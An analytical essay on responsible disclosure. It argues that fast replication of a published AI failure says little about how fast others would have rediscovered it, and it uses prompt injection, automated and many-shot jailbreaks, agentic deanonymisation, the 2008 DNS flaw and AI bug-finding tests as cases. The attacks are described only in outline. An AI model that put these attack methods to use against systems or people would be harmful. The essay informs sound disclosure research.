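# Why fast replication after publication does not show fast independent rediscovery

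## The inference from fast replication, and the two times it confuses

In September 2022 people on Twitter copied prompt injection within days of seeing it demonstrated, although someone had privately reported the same weakness four months earlier. Prompt injection makes a language model obey instructions inserted into text it should only process, such as a passage for translation. Riley Goodside, who experimented publicly with such models, posted examples on 11 September. Willison (2022) named the weakness the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and from 15 September Twitter users used it to take over a recruitment company's automated account.

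Much research in AI safety and security consists of finding and publishing failures like this one, and others often copy them quickly. Some observers infer from the speed of the copying that someone else would soon have found the failure anyway, so publishing it changed little. Someone else had in fact found prompt injection and reported it in May, but the copying was not evidence of that, because it would have been just as fast without the May report.

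Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People reproduced the failure soon after its publication.
2. What people reproduce quickly is easy to find.
3. What is easy to find, someone else would soon have found.
4. Therefore the publication brought knowledge of the failure forward by very little.

Step 1 is usually documented. The first problem is the word "easy" in step 2, because the people in step 1 had a description that the people in step 3 would not have had. Step 3 also depends on somebody having been looking. Step 4 is unclear about whose knowledge it means, and this matters a good deal.

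The argument needs evidence that when a failure is easy to copy, it is probably also easy to stumble on. It is still a natural argument to make, because a failure that anyone can trigger with a line of typed text seems to be both, and some failures will be.

### Terms

A failure mode, or failure for short, is a repeatable way that a system behaves wrongly or unsafely. Replication means reproducing a failure after reading or hearing a description of it. The replication lag is the time from publication to the first successful replication.

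Independent rediscovery means finding the same failure without information that comes from the first finder, so someone who has seen a screenshot or heard a rumour no longer qualifies. The counterfactual rediscovery time is how long after the actual publication date someone else would have found the failure if the first finder had not published it. People have to estimate this time because the first finder did publish, whereas they can often calculate the replication lag from known dates.

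The discovery rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance per unit of time that another party finds the failure, given that none has yet. If it stays constant at 5% a month, the average wait for a rediscovery is 20 months, and at 30% it is a little over three months.

Five more terms concern the evidence:

- Censoring is the end of observation before the event of interest has happened, so that observers know only a lower limit on its time.
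- Concurrent work is work on the same finding that was under way or complete before its authors could have learned of the first publication.
- A private report is a dated, non-public notice of a failure to the developer or to another party able to fix it.
- A duplicate report is a second private report of a flaw that someone else has already reported.
- Dormancy is the time during which a failure existed, and people could have found it, but so far as anyone knows nobody had.

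### Found by whom?

"Someone else would have found it" can mean that someone, no matter who, would have found it, that someone would have found and published it, or that someone who would misuse it would have found it. Each meaning has its own counterfactual rediscovery time.

An invented example shows how much the two times can differ. Suppose that on 1 March 2024 a university group publishes a way to make a customer-service model reveal other customers' details, and strangers reproduce it on 3 March. Now suppose instead that the group had told no one, and events had gone as follows.

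| What would have happened without the publication | Date | Time after 1 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A tester at another company stumbles on the failure and notes it in an internal file | May 2024 | 2 months |
| A second university group finds it and publishes | March 2026 | 2 years |
| A fraud ring finds it through its own experiments | March 2029 | 5 years |

The replication lag is two days under every interpretation. It would still be two days if the tester had never come across the failure, or if the fraud ring had found it in April 2024.

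The time until anyone finds the failure can never be longer than the time until it becomes public or the time until it reaches a misuser, since a publisher and a fraudster each count as someone. So evidence that somebody would have found it soon puts no upper limit on the other two times. Either of those two can be shorter. A fraud ring may find the failure before it becomes public and keep quiet, or may never find it because the developer retires the model or happens to repair it first.

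A judgement about harm should use the date when misusers would have had the knowledge by any route. In the invented case, a fraud ring that reads research papers would have learned of the failure from the second university group in March 2026, three years before finding it unaided. The publication therefore brought that date forward by two years. A defender of the publication who pointed to the tester in May 2024 would have understated the change by a factor of twelve.

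### Applying knowledge and discovering it

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) built a framework around this kind of distinction in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They listed the factors that determine whether publishing AI research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. One is "counterfactual possession", meaning that the would-be attacker acquires the knowledge even without the publication, by discovering it independently, getting it from other attackers, or learning it from another research group's publication. A separate factor is "absorption and application capacity", which is how far attackers who read the research can understand and use it.

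Replication lag is evidence about readers' capacity to apply what they read, while counterfactual rediscovery time concerns counterfactual possession, or whether they would have had the knowledge without the publication. The argument from fast replication infers fast rediscovery from a short replication lag. But in this framework, a publication changes more when more readers can apply it, and less when more of them would have had the knowledge anyway.

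Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publication most helps actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. They described two ways the zone can widen. In what they called the Einstein case, only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge, so almost nobody is too capable to be in the zone. In the "script kiddie" case (hackers' slang for people who run attacks that others wrote), applying the knowledge takes hardly any skill, so almost nobody is too unskilled to benefit. A single failure can fit both descriptions. It would have a replication lag of hours but might have gone undiscovered for years without publication, and publishing it would have about as large an effect as publication can have. One would therefore expect many quick replications in the worst case as well as in the harmless one.

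They made the point about AI directly when discussing state-run disinformation. They wrote that a range of actors may be able to recreate code or a model from a research paper, while very few outside the research community may be capable of the original insight. This argument is conceptual and tentative, and the paper has no measurements of how often actors can replicate a result they could not have discovered. They also advised against judging a publication's effect by the most capable attackers alone, since it can change little for a well-staffed state agency but a lot for less capable attackers.

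Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers deciding whether to publish should not consider whether another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This is a sound rule for deciding whether to publish, because if every group excuses itself by pointing to the next one, no group ever holds anything back. But anyone who wants to know how much a particular publication changed still has to estimate when the next group would have published.

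*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) later adopted the framework, including its factual claim that software vulnerabilities are easy to find, so attackers probably have them already. People can test this claim, for instance by counting duplicate reports of the same vulnerability. It may not hold for failures of AI systems.

### Where replication speed is the right measure

The GPT-2 case, which prompted much of this debate, includes a sound argument that resembles the faulty one. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and published a paper and the smallest version. It held back the larger versions because it feared misuse, and released the largest nine months later.

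Before that release, two master's students at Brown University built their own copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *OpenGPT-2*, reported that the students had never worked on language modelling before, that they adapted code from an existing model, Grover, and that the computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They concluded that many interested parties could do the same, and that OpenAI was wrong to base its strategy of delay on the model being difficult to replicate. OpenAI came to a similar view. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, wrote that once the company had described the model and released a smaller one, motivated actors could replicate the results whether or not it released the rest.

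Here the question was how long withholding an artefact (the trained model) delays people who have already read how to make it. Replication lag measures that delay, at least approximately. It does not show whether anyone would have built such a model by late 2019 if OpenAI had published nothing in February, because the students worked from OpenAI's paper.

The same applies to anyone who has published the outline of a failure and is deciding whether to withhold the details. If outsiders can work out the details within a week, withholding them delays outsiders by at most a week. Whether they should have published the outline is a separate question.

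### Authors who say that others would have found it

Authors who publish attacks on language models often say that others would have found the same attacks. These claims vary in strength and in the reasons behind them.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published an automated way of producing jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give answers its training taught it to refuse. They wrote that their techniques were straightforward to implement, had appeared in similar forms before and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team". That claim gives no date, and it would be true even if rediscovery took five years. The paper's conclusion gives some reason to doubt that it would have been quick: despite a decade of work on related attacks, researchers had made relatively little progress on reliable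 ones against these models, although the chat models had been in wide use for less than a year. Replication was almost immediate. Willison (2023) tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT on 27 July, the day he linked to the paper, and it worked as described. He only had to paste it in, so his success shows that the string worked but is almost no evidence of how hard the method was to devise.

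Two months later *GPTFUZZER* (2023), which described another automated jailbreaking method, gave nearly the same justification: the methods were straightforward, earlier literature had alluded to them, and any team with dedication and resources could potentially do the same. The similarity suggests that such justifications are partly a convention of ethics statements, which is a reason to give them little weight as separate testimony.

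Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) gives better grounds for expecting rediscovery. It described a jailbreak that exploits the very long inputs newer models accept, and the company thought it likely that the attack "could soon independently be discovered (if it hasn't been already)". It too pointed to the attack's simplicity, but it added that researchers had already studied versions with short inputs and that long inputs were attracting a lot of attention. The two added reasons support expecting a high discovery rate because they bear on how many people were looking for similar attacks, and outsiders can check them. Anthropic had by then briefed other developers and academic researchers in confidence. This was sensible for getting the problem fixed, but it meant that those people could no longer rediscover the attack independently.

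Anthropic released 1,250 interview transcripts on 4 December 2025. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) showed that widely available models with web search could link some of them to published papers, and so in some cases to a named scientist. Of 24 transcripts that mentioned a publication, the method identified the work in six, at under 50 cents and about four minutes per attempt. Li judged the added risk of publishing to be limited because the tools were common and the attack needed no special skill, which made discovery by motivated attackers "plausible and potentially already underway". How easily the attack can be run is weak evidence that others would discover it. The paper also reports that Li wrote to Anthropic about the problem on 5 December, one day after the release, which is stronger evidence, though Li did not use it for this purpose. When one researcher finds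 a failure within a day of its becoming possible to find, others looking at the same data may well not be far behind, although a single quick finder could also be unusually good.

Li nonetheless withheld the prompts and the step-by-step procedure. This is consistent if others were about to think of the general idea but not the working details, so the "it" in "others would have found it" can refer to different amounts of knowledge.

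Some authors make a related argument, that what they published was already known. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports that its author notified no vendor before publication because the framing strategies that succeeded were general categories documented in earlier literature. Readers can check that claim about the past in the literature, whereas the claim that others would soon have found the same thing is a forecast about events that publication prevented.

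### What hangs on it

The risk of withholding details depends on how quickly others would discover the failure independently. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) offered two vendors a window of about 90 days before publication. With a constant discovery rate of 5% a month, the chance that someone else finds the failure within three months is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. At 30% a month, it is about 66%. At the lower rate, waiting three months adds little risk and may give the vendors time for a repair. At the higher rate, someone else will probably find the failure before the three months are over, while users have had no warning. A replication lag of two days after publication is compatible with either rate.

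Researchers do decide both ways. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper on jailbreaks that use ciphers, reports what its authors believe is the first attack of its kind on commercial models. They are withholding their findings for now to give developers time to respond, which makes most sense if they expect no one else to find the attack in the meantime. In 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and OpenAI hosted a dinner at which researchers acted as a mock publication review panel. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019) concluded from the dinner and a later session that a decision not to publish "may only delay" similar research by "a few months or years". They suggested asking what protective work a delay would allow. The answer depends heavily on whether the delay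 would last months or years.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) asks those who disclose a weakness to judge whether the release only documents it or makes it substantially easier for people with less skill or money to exploit. Judging this requires comparing people who read the description with people who never saw it, and replications come only from people who read it.

People can also use the argument to withhold credit. A reviewer or rival can say that anyone could have produced the first demonstration, since so many people did so within the week. "No harm done" and "no value added" both rest on step 4, that the publication brought knowledge forward by very little, so a person cannot accept the steps leading to it when defending a publication and reject them when assigning credit. Nor can authors easily say that publication saved attackers only a few weeks but gave defenders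 a long head start, unless they can show that defenders would have taken longer than attackers to find the failure, or that defenders made better use of the same few weeks.

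## Why checking a described failure is cheaper than finding it

People can quickly reproduce a failure that is hard to find, contrary to step 2 of the argument. Suppose that testers could check 2,000 behaviours of an AI system, that exactly one of them is faulty, and that each check takes an hour. Someone who has read a paper describing the fault needs only one check. Everyone else has to work through the list until they find the fault.

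A single team that works through a list of 2,000 candidates at 10 tests a week, in random order and without repeats, needs about 1,000 tests on average to find the fault, which takes 100 weeks. If twenty such teams search independently, the first to find it does so after about 95 tests on average, in under ten weeks. In general, when k teams each search a list of N candidates this way, the first find comes after about N/(k + 1) tests per team, which here is 2,000/21.

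The same rule gives the time to rediscovery, because the teams' discoveries are evenly spaced on average. If the first of twenty teams to find the fault tells nobody, the next team can be expected to find it about 95 tests later.

| Teams searching | Candidates | Replication by a reader | First find | Next find, if the first finder publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 hour | 100 weeks | never |
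| 2 | 2,000 | 1 hour | 67 weeks | 67 weeks later |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1 hour | 9.5 weeks | 9.5 weeks later |
| 20 | 4,000 | 1 hour | 19 weeks | 19 weeks later |

The last column gives the time it would take someone else to find the failure if the first finder, who would otherwise have published at once, had withheld it. This time ranges from under ten weeks to never, while replication takes an hour in every row. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the search time but doesn't change the replication time.

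Replication time does indicate how much work a single test takes. If each test took 40 hours of work instead of one, replication and search would both take 40 times as much work. A short replication lag is therefore some evidence of fast rediscovery, because it rules out laborious tests as a reason for a slow search. But the number of candidates and the number of teams can easily matter more, and we can't infer either from the lag.

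The model is crude, and some of its assumptions exaggerate the gap. Experienced testers do not search in random order. If they guess well enough that the fault is among the first 100 candidates they try, one team needs about 50 tests. A system may also have several faulty behaviours that amount to the same failure. If 15 of them are on the list, one team would find one after about 125 tests.

The most important assumption is probably that a failed test gives no hint about where to look next. If every test showed which half of the remaining list contained the fault, 11 tests would be enough. Some failures of AI systems may give hints like this, for instance when a model's answers become slightly less guarded as the tester gets closer to an input that works. Step 2 is roughly right for those failures.

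Other assumptions make the gap between checking and finding look too small. In the model, every tester has the faulty behaviour on their list, recognises it when they see it, and keeps testing until they find it. In practice, a failure can go unfound because nobody thought to try that kind of thing.

### What a publication tells its readers

Readers of a full publication learn that a failure exists, where it is, how to trigger it, and that it matters. Each of these facts shortens the search in a different way, and authors can release some without the others.

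Knowing that a failure exists keeps people searching, although it does not shorten the list of tests. Suppose a team starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the list contains a failure. After 1,800 tests without finding one, it should put that chance at about 9%, and the chance that the next test finds one at 1 in 2,200. A team that knew the list contained a failure would put the chance for the next test at 1 in 200, so it would have good reason to continue when the first team had good reason to stop.

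A team that knows where the failure is has fewer behaviours to test. If the authors reveal only that the fault lies in how the system handles one kind of document, and 40 of the 2,000 behaviours concern such documents, a single team needs about 20 tests, which take two weeks instead of 100. If the team also knows the trigger, it has only one behaviour to test.

Knowing that the failure matters draws in more teams and also helps testers recognise it. Suppose a tester who sees the faulty behaviour recognises it as a fault only one time in four and otherwise dismisses it as a quirk. A team working through the list repeatedly would then need about 7,000 tests on average to identify the fault, which would take more than 13 years at 10 tests a week. A reader who already knows what the behaviour means would not mistake it for a quirk.

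These effects multiply. Suppose the authors announce a serious fault in the handling of that kind of document and withhold only the trigger. If twenty teams then take up the 40 candidates, one of them will find the trigger after each has run two or three tests. At two tests per working day, that happens by the second day. Without the announcement, the same twenty teams would have needed nearly ten weeks, even if all of them had been searching.

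### The DNS flaw of 2008

Something similar happened in July 2008 with a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found the flaw early that year. It would let attackers send people to malicious sites or hijack their e-mail. According to a timeline presented by Faber (2008), the first contact with CERT, which coordinates the repair of such flaws, came on 19 March. Engineers met at Microsoft on 31 March to plan a repair, and CERT then contacted roughly 150 vendors.

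On 8 July Kaminsky and the vendors announced the flaw and released the patches together. Kaminsky held back the details until a conference talk on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate before then. Claburn (2008) reported from the talk, in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*, that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, had found the flaw 51 hours after the announcement. Kaminsky (2008) also gave a time of about two days for the first find in *Black Ops 2008*, the slides for a later version of the talk.

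The flaw then became public on 21 July, thirteen days after the announcement and sixteen days before the planned date. DNS-OARC, a research centre for people who run DNS servers, lists the events in order. A researcher, whom Claburn names as Halvar Flake, posted a guess that was more or less right. The security firm Matasano confirmed it in a blog post that it soon withdrew, and working attack code was out on 23 July. (DNS-OARC dates Kaminsky's talk to 7 August, but Claburn's report of it appeared on the 6th.)

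De Boer started from Kaminsky's announcement, so the 51 hours are a replication lag, though from an incomplete description. Citing that lag as evidence that the flaw was about to surface anyway would be the mistake in step 2. The mistake is especially tempting here because nobody had published the trigger and de Boer had to work it out.

Once researchers knew that there was a flaw to find, one of them needed about two days to find it. Before the announcement, it had gone undetected for around 25 years, according to Edge (2008) in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*. DNS-OARC's timeline also records no outside find between the first contact with CERT and 8 July, a period of at least 111 days. Someone may have found the flaw earlier and kept quiet, and even after 25 years, someone else could have been a month from finding it when Kaminsky did.

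There are signs that others were close to finding the flaw. Duo's *The Great DNS Vulnerability of 2008 by Dan Kaminsky* relates that Daniel Bernstein had warned about the underlying mistake in 1999 and that, by Kaminsky's account, nobody listened. Edge notes that Bernstein's own DNS software had for years used the repair that the vendors adopted. When Kaminsky found the flaw, another developer was drafting a standard on resistance to forged DNS answers. Kaminsky had not known about the draft, but he later remarked that its central assumption was so mistaken that a flaw of this sort had to exist. A careful reader of the draft might have reached the same conclusion within the year. These facts help in estimating how long independent rediscovery would have taken, and they would have been just as relevant if de Boer had needed two months.

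The case is imperfect evidence of how much it helps just to know that a flaw exists, because the announcement also told researchers which system was affected, what kind of attack the flaw allowed and how seriously the vendors took it. Anyone could also examine the patches to see what the vendors had changed. Kaminsky had hoped that the patches would not reveal the flaw, but afterwards wrote that "the idea that a bug can't be reverse engineered is officially discredited". So researchers had three of the four pieces of knowledge and a strong clue to the trigger.

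The public guess of 21 July is weaker evidence than the private find. Writing that day in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, natron (2008), a contributor to a security mailing list, said that Flake's guess was close but incomplete, and mostly restated known problems. According to natron, Matasano, which Kaminsky had briefed in advance, supplied the missing part. DNS-OARC records that Kaminsky gave the details in confidence to some sceptical colleagues on 9 July, so hints may have been circulating from the second day. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, thought that too many people knew the secret for it to last, and that others who knew the general idea were "too smart not to speculate on the details".

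Withholding the trigger may still have helped. Claburn reports that 85% of the servers tested through Kaminsky's blog were vulnerable on 8 and 9 July, and just over 50% on 25 July. Operators who test their servers are presumably more careful than most, so the vulnerable share of all servers was probably higher on those dates.

### When even a description is not enough

Readers do not always find copying easy, and the best-known example is the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one early in 1968. The work remained secret for two years, and British scientists mostly learned of it from a short item in *New Scientist* in January 1970. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and he described them in *The TEA Set* (1974).

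Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. Every laboratory that built a working laser had visited or telephoned another that already had one, or had taken on someone from such a laboratory. Learning from someone who had read all the details but had never built the laser did not work either. Yet the laser was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

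Part of the reason was that the builders held details back. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors did the work, but never enough for others to repeat it. But the builders also did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of the wire connecting a heavy capacitor to the upper electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People with only a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench, so the wire was too long and the laser did not work.

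In the search model, these readers had the right candidate but could not run the test. The trigger for a jailbreak is usually a piece of text, which a paper can reproduce exactly, so replication is often almost immediate. A failure that appears only after particular training is more like the laser, because the result may depend on settings that the researchers did not think to report. Comparing the replication lags of two such failures would show a good deal about how well each can be conveyed in writing, but very little about which was harder to discover.

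### A limit in one direction only

Rediscovering a failure from nothing takes at least as long as replicating it from a complete description, because the searcher has to find the failure before demonstrating it. If finding it takes time F and demonstrating it takes time D, the same people would need D to replicate the failure and F + D to rediscover it. F could be an hour or ten years, so D sets no upper limit on how long rediscovery takes.

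Slow replication is therefore evidence that independent rediscovery would be slow, but fast replication is only very weak evidence that it would be fast. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that half of all failures are easy to find and half are hard, and that readers reproduce 95% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones within a week. If readers reproduce a failure within the week, the chance that it was easy to find rises from 50% to 54%. If they do not, the chance falls to 20%. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but fast replication does little to distinguish the two kinds as long as readers can also reproduce most of the hard failures quickly.

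Even the lower limit holds only when the people being compared are equally skilled and equally keen to succeed. If nobody reproduces a failure for a year because nobody cares to try, we can't tell from the delay how hard the failure is to demonstrate, let alone to find.

A description can also hinder replication. One model of the TEA laser needed specially shaped electrodes, and the laboratory that had developed it supplied equations for the shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratory that stuck to the equations could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. A team without the equations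 might never have attempted such precision.

A more important exception arises when other groups have already done part of the work. Suppose that reproducing a failure takes six months even with the paper in hand, and that another group began its own project five months before publication. That group may find the failure a month after publication, well before the first reader reproduces it. The lower limit still holds for each group's total effort, but the counterfactual rediscovery time is measured from the publication date, when the other group has already done most of its work.

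The laser shows this as well. Eighteen months after the first news, nobody in the study had managed to copy it from writing alone. Yet Collins notes that a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version, so the failure to copy the laser did not mean that no other laboratory was close to that version. The same two laboratories had apparently not thought of the simpler version, which took a practised builder only days to make, so for them at least it was the harder one to think of.

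Later tools are the other main exception, because they can speed up both finding a failure and demonstrating it. Someone with better software in 2026 might find a failure in less than the six months a skilled person needed to reproduce it in 2024. Automation may also shorten the search more than it shortens the check. A program that runs 2,000 tests a night would finish the search model's whole list by morning. Rediscovery would then take little longer than replication, provided that somebody runs the program and the faulty behaviour is on its list. In 2026, researchers tested how far AI models have closed this gap by giving them known software bugs with and without the bugs' locations.

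### Why a described failure looks obvious

People probably overlook the difference between checking and finding partly because a discovery looks easier once someone has explained it. Edge called the DNS flaw "obvious, in retrospect" in the same sentence that gave its age as around 25 years. Collins wrote that the idea behind the simpler TEA laser was, in retrospect, very simple, although its inventors had been told, in writing and verbally, that it could not possibly work. They submitted an article about the laser in late 1969, but the journal rejected it because the referee did not find it particularly interesting.

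People who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the basic design, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. For each of four other groups, the passage ended with a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened, so most of these groups received a false report.

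In all 24 comparisons across six versions of the experiment, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had occurred. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. In one version, students who had read that the British won put the probability of a British victory at 57.2%, compared with 33.8% among students who did not know the outcome. On average, a report that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger when the outcome had seemed unlikely beforehand. If the same holds for failures of AI systems, hindsight will distort judgement most about the failures that nobody expected.

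In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher. In the third, students who had read the outcome guessed how other students, who had not, had answered, and their estimates were 8.7 points higher. Neither figure differed significantly from the original 10.8. The third task is the closest to the judgement in step 2, because a person who says that others would soon have found a failure is estimating what people without the description would have thought of.

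The outcome the students had read about also affected which facts in the passage they considered relevant. Those who had read of a British victory gave a good deal of weight to a remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it much less. Something similar may happen when authors or reviewers look back through earlier papers and notice how many contained hints of a new attack. Those hints may be real, but the same literature usually contains as many hints of attacks that do not work, and nobody has a reason to go back and collect those.

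Fischhoff suggested that people who know an outcome may reason backwards from it, like someone who solves a maze from the exit and does not see the wrong turns they could have taken from the entrance. In the search model, a reader sees a short path from ordinary testing to the one faulty behaviour, but not the other 1,999 behaviours that would have looked just as promising.

Later studies differ on how strong the effect is. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failed ones. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated a related 1977 experiment on how people judge the results of scientific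 studies, a topic closer to this report's subject than wars are. With 608 people, they found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

By contrast, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failure that FORRT lists, from 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words, so the two may describe the same data. The effect is probably real, but it may be smaller than the original figures suggest and may depend on the people and the material.

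Part of the shift in judgement can also be reasonable. Fischhoff conceded that someone who learns how an event ended may learn something true about events of that kind. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier finding that people who showed hindsight bias after learning some facts also made better estimates about new cases in the same field. Likewise, a reader of a jailbreak paper may better understand how fragile such models are, and may be right to expect that others will find other attacks.

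These experiments all gave people a short passage and a fixed set of outcomes, and none asked them to judge how long a discovery would have taken. The results are a reason to distrust the impression that a failure was obvious, but they do not show that any particular failure was obscure. Fischhoff's students could not ignore the outcome even when told to, which suggests that experts who have read a paper will struggle to say how hard its finding was to reach. A better method, modeled on the group that read only the passage, is to give the system to capable testers who have not heard of the failure and record how many find it and how soon.

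## The same software bugs with and without the location given

In April and May 2026, several groups asked AI models to find software flaws that someone had already found, and varied how much they revealed about where to look. Models are useful for this test because a model trained before a flaw became public cannot have learned about it in training.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) had already built a large test set on this plan, called *CyberGym*. It holds 1,507 past flaws, and a tester can receive the code alone, the code with a written description of the flaw, or further clues. They cite estimates that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report, and that automated tools that feed programs random inputs take a median of 324 days to reveal one. The ratio between these figures means little because one is for people and the other for machines, but the search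 model would predict a gap of this kind.

The 2026 tests covered far fewer flaws. Two of them, which had just become famous, appear in nearly every test.

### What Anthropic started from

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it offered only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, two free operating systems. The FreeBSD flaw is of a common kind and lets an outsider take over a server. An outsider can use the OpenBSD flaw to crash a machine, but it is much subtler because several conditions have to combine.

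The researchers chose the software project, gave the model its source code and a working copy, and asked it in a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files, starting with the highest rated. The model found the FreeBSD flaw after several hours and hundreds of files.

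The OpenBSD flaw was found in a set of about a thousand runs that cost a total of under $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could tell beforehand which run would succeed. Someone who knew which run to repeat could therefore find the flaw for under $50 instead of up to $20,000. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the same thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, at perhaps a few hundred dollars each.

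If the true success rate is one run in a thousand, a second search of the same size with the same model would have about a 63% chance of finding the OpenBSD flaw again. But a single success is weak evidence of the rate, and is compatible with a chance of rediscovery anywhere from about 3% to over 99%.

### Given the function

The security company AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. Its founder, Fort, had published a replication in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by 9 April, so the replication lag was at most two days.

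Fort gave eight models the one function (a short, named block of code) that contained the FreeBSD flaw. He told them what the function was for and which of its inputs arrived over the network, and asked them to assess it for vulnerabilities. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and all eight detected the flaw. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for any one piece of text) and was very cheap to run.

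For the OpenBSD flaw, Fort again gave the models the function, and he added a hint, which *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* quotes, about the kind of arithmetic to consider. He graded their answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, a model with 5.1 billion active parameters, recovered the whole published chain of reasoning and proposed essentially the real fix. Kimi K2 recovered part of the chain and got an A−. The other six did worse, including one that had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but called the OpenBSD code robust.

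The models still had to work out what was wrong with the code, but they did not have to choose the file or function, and the question suggested that there was something to find. Fort acknowledged this and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, while three other models were wrong about the repaired code every time. A model that calls any code of this sort vulnerable would pass the original test, so those three models' detections are very weak evidence of skill.

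False alarms matter most in a search. In the search model's list of 2,000 candidates, a tester with these error rates would flag the one real fault and about 1,333 sound behaviours, shortening the list by only a third. The false alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code, which looks less like faulty code than a repaired function does.

Mythos Preview seems to have done much better on this measure. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of its 23,019 candidate flaws by 22 May and confirmed 91% of those 1,900. The reviewed candidates may not be typical, because Anthropic's practice was to send the most severe ones for review first.

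### Given only the file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) is the cleanest comparison because it changed the amount of code while keeping the models and scoring the same. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran five models eight times each on both flaws, first with the whole file and then with the function alone. It asked the models to find the vulnerability but gave no hint of what it was.

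When given the whole FreeBSD file, 2 of 40 runs made the flaw their main finding and explained part of how it worked, compared with about 25 when given only the function. For OpenBSD, 1 of 40 runs given the file identified at least two of the flaw's three parts, compared with about 29 given only the function. These counts are approximate because Semgrep's tables give slightly different numbers. Some of the other whole-file runs came close. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, pointed to the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but only after reporting something else.

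Semgrep concluded that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints". Its own results support that only if giving a model the relevant function counts as such a hint. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both explained part of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs when they were given only the function.

The same runs give an idea of how much Fort's OpenBSD hint helped. The hint mentioned the arithmetic, which was the part of the flaw that models usually missed without help. Only 4 of Semgrep's 40 function-only runs identified it, and one of those then called the code safe. Even with the hint, most of Fort's models did not fully work out that part.

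Supplying the file that contains the flaw already helps a great deal. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 7.5 million lines of code, while the file has 1,653 and the relevant function about 58. Supplying the file therefore narrows the search by a factor of about 4,500, and supplying the function narrows it by a further factor of 28. The first factor overstates the work saved, because most kernel files are poor candidates, but Mythos Preview still went through hundreds of files.

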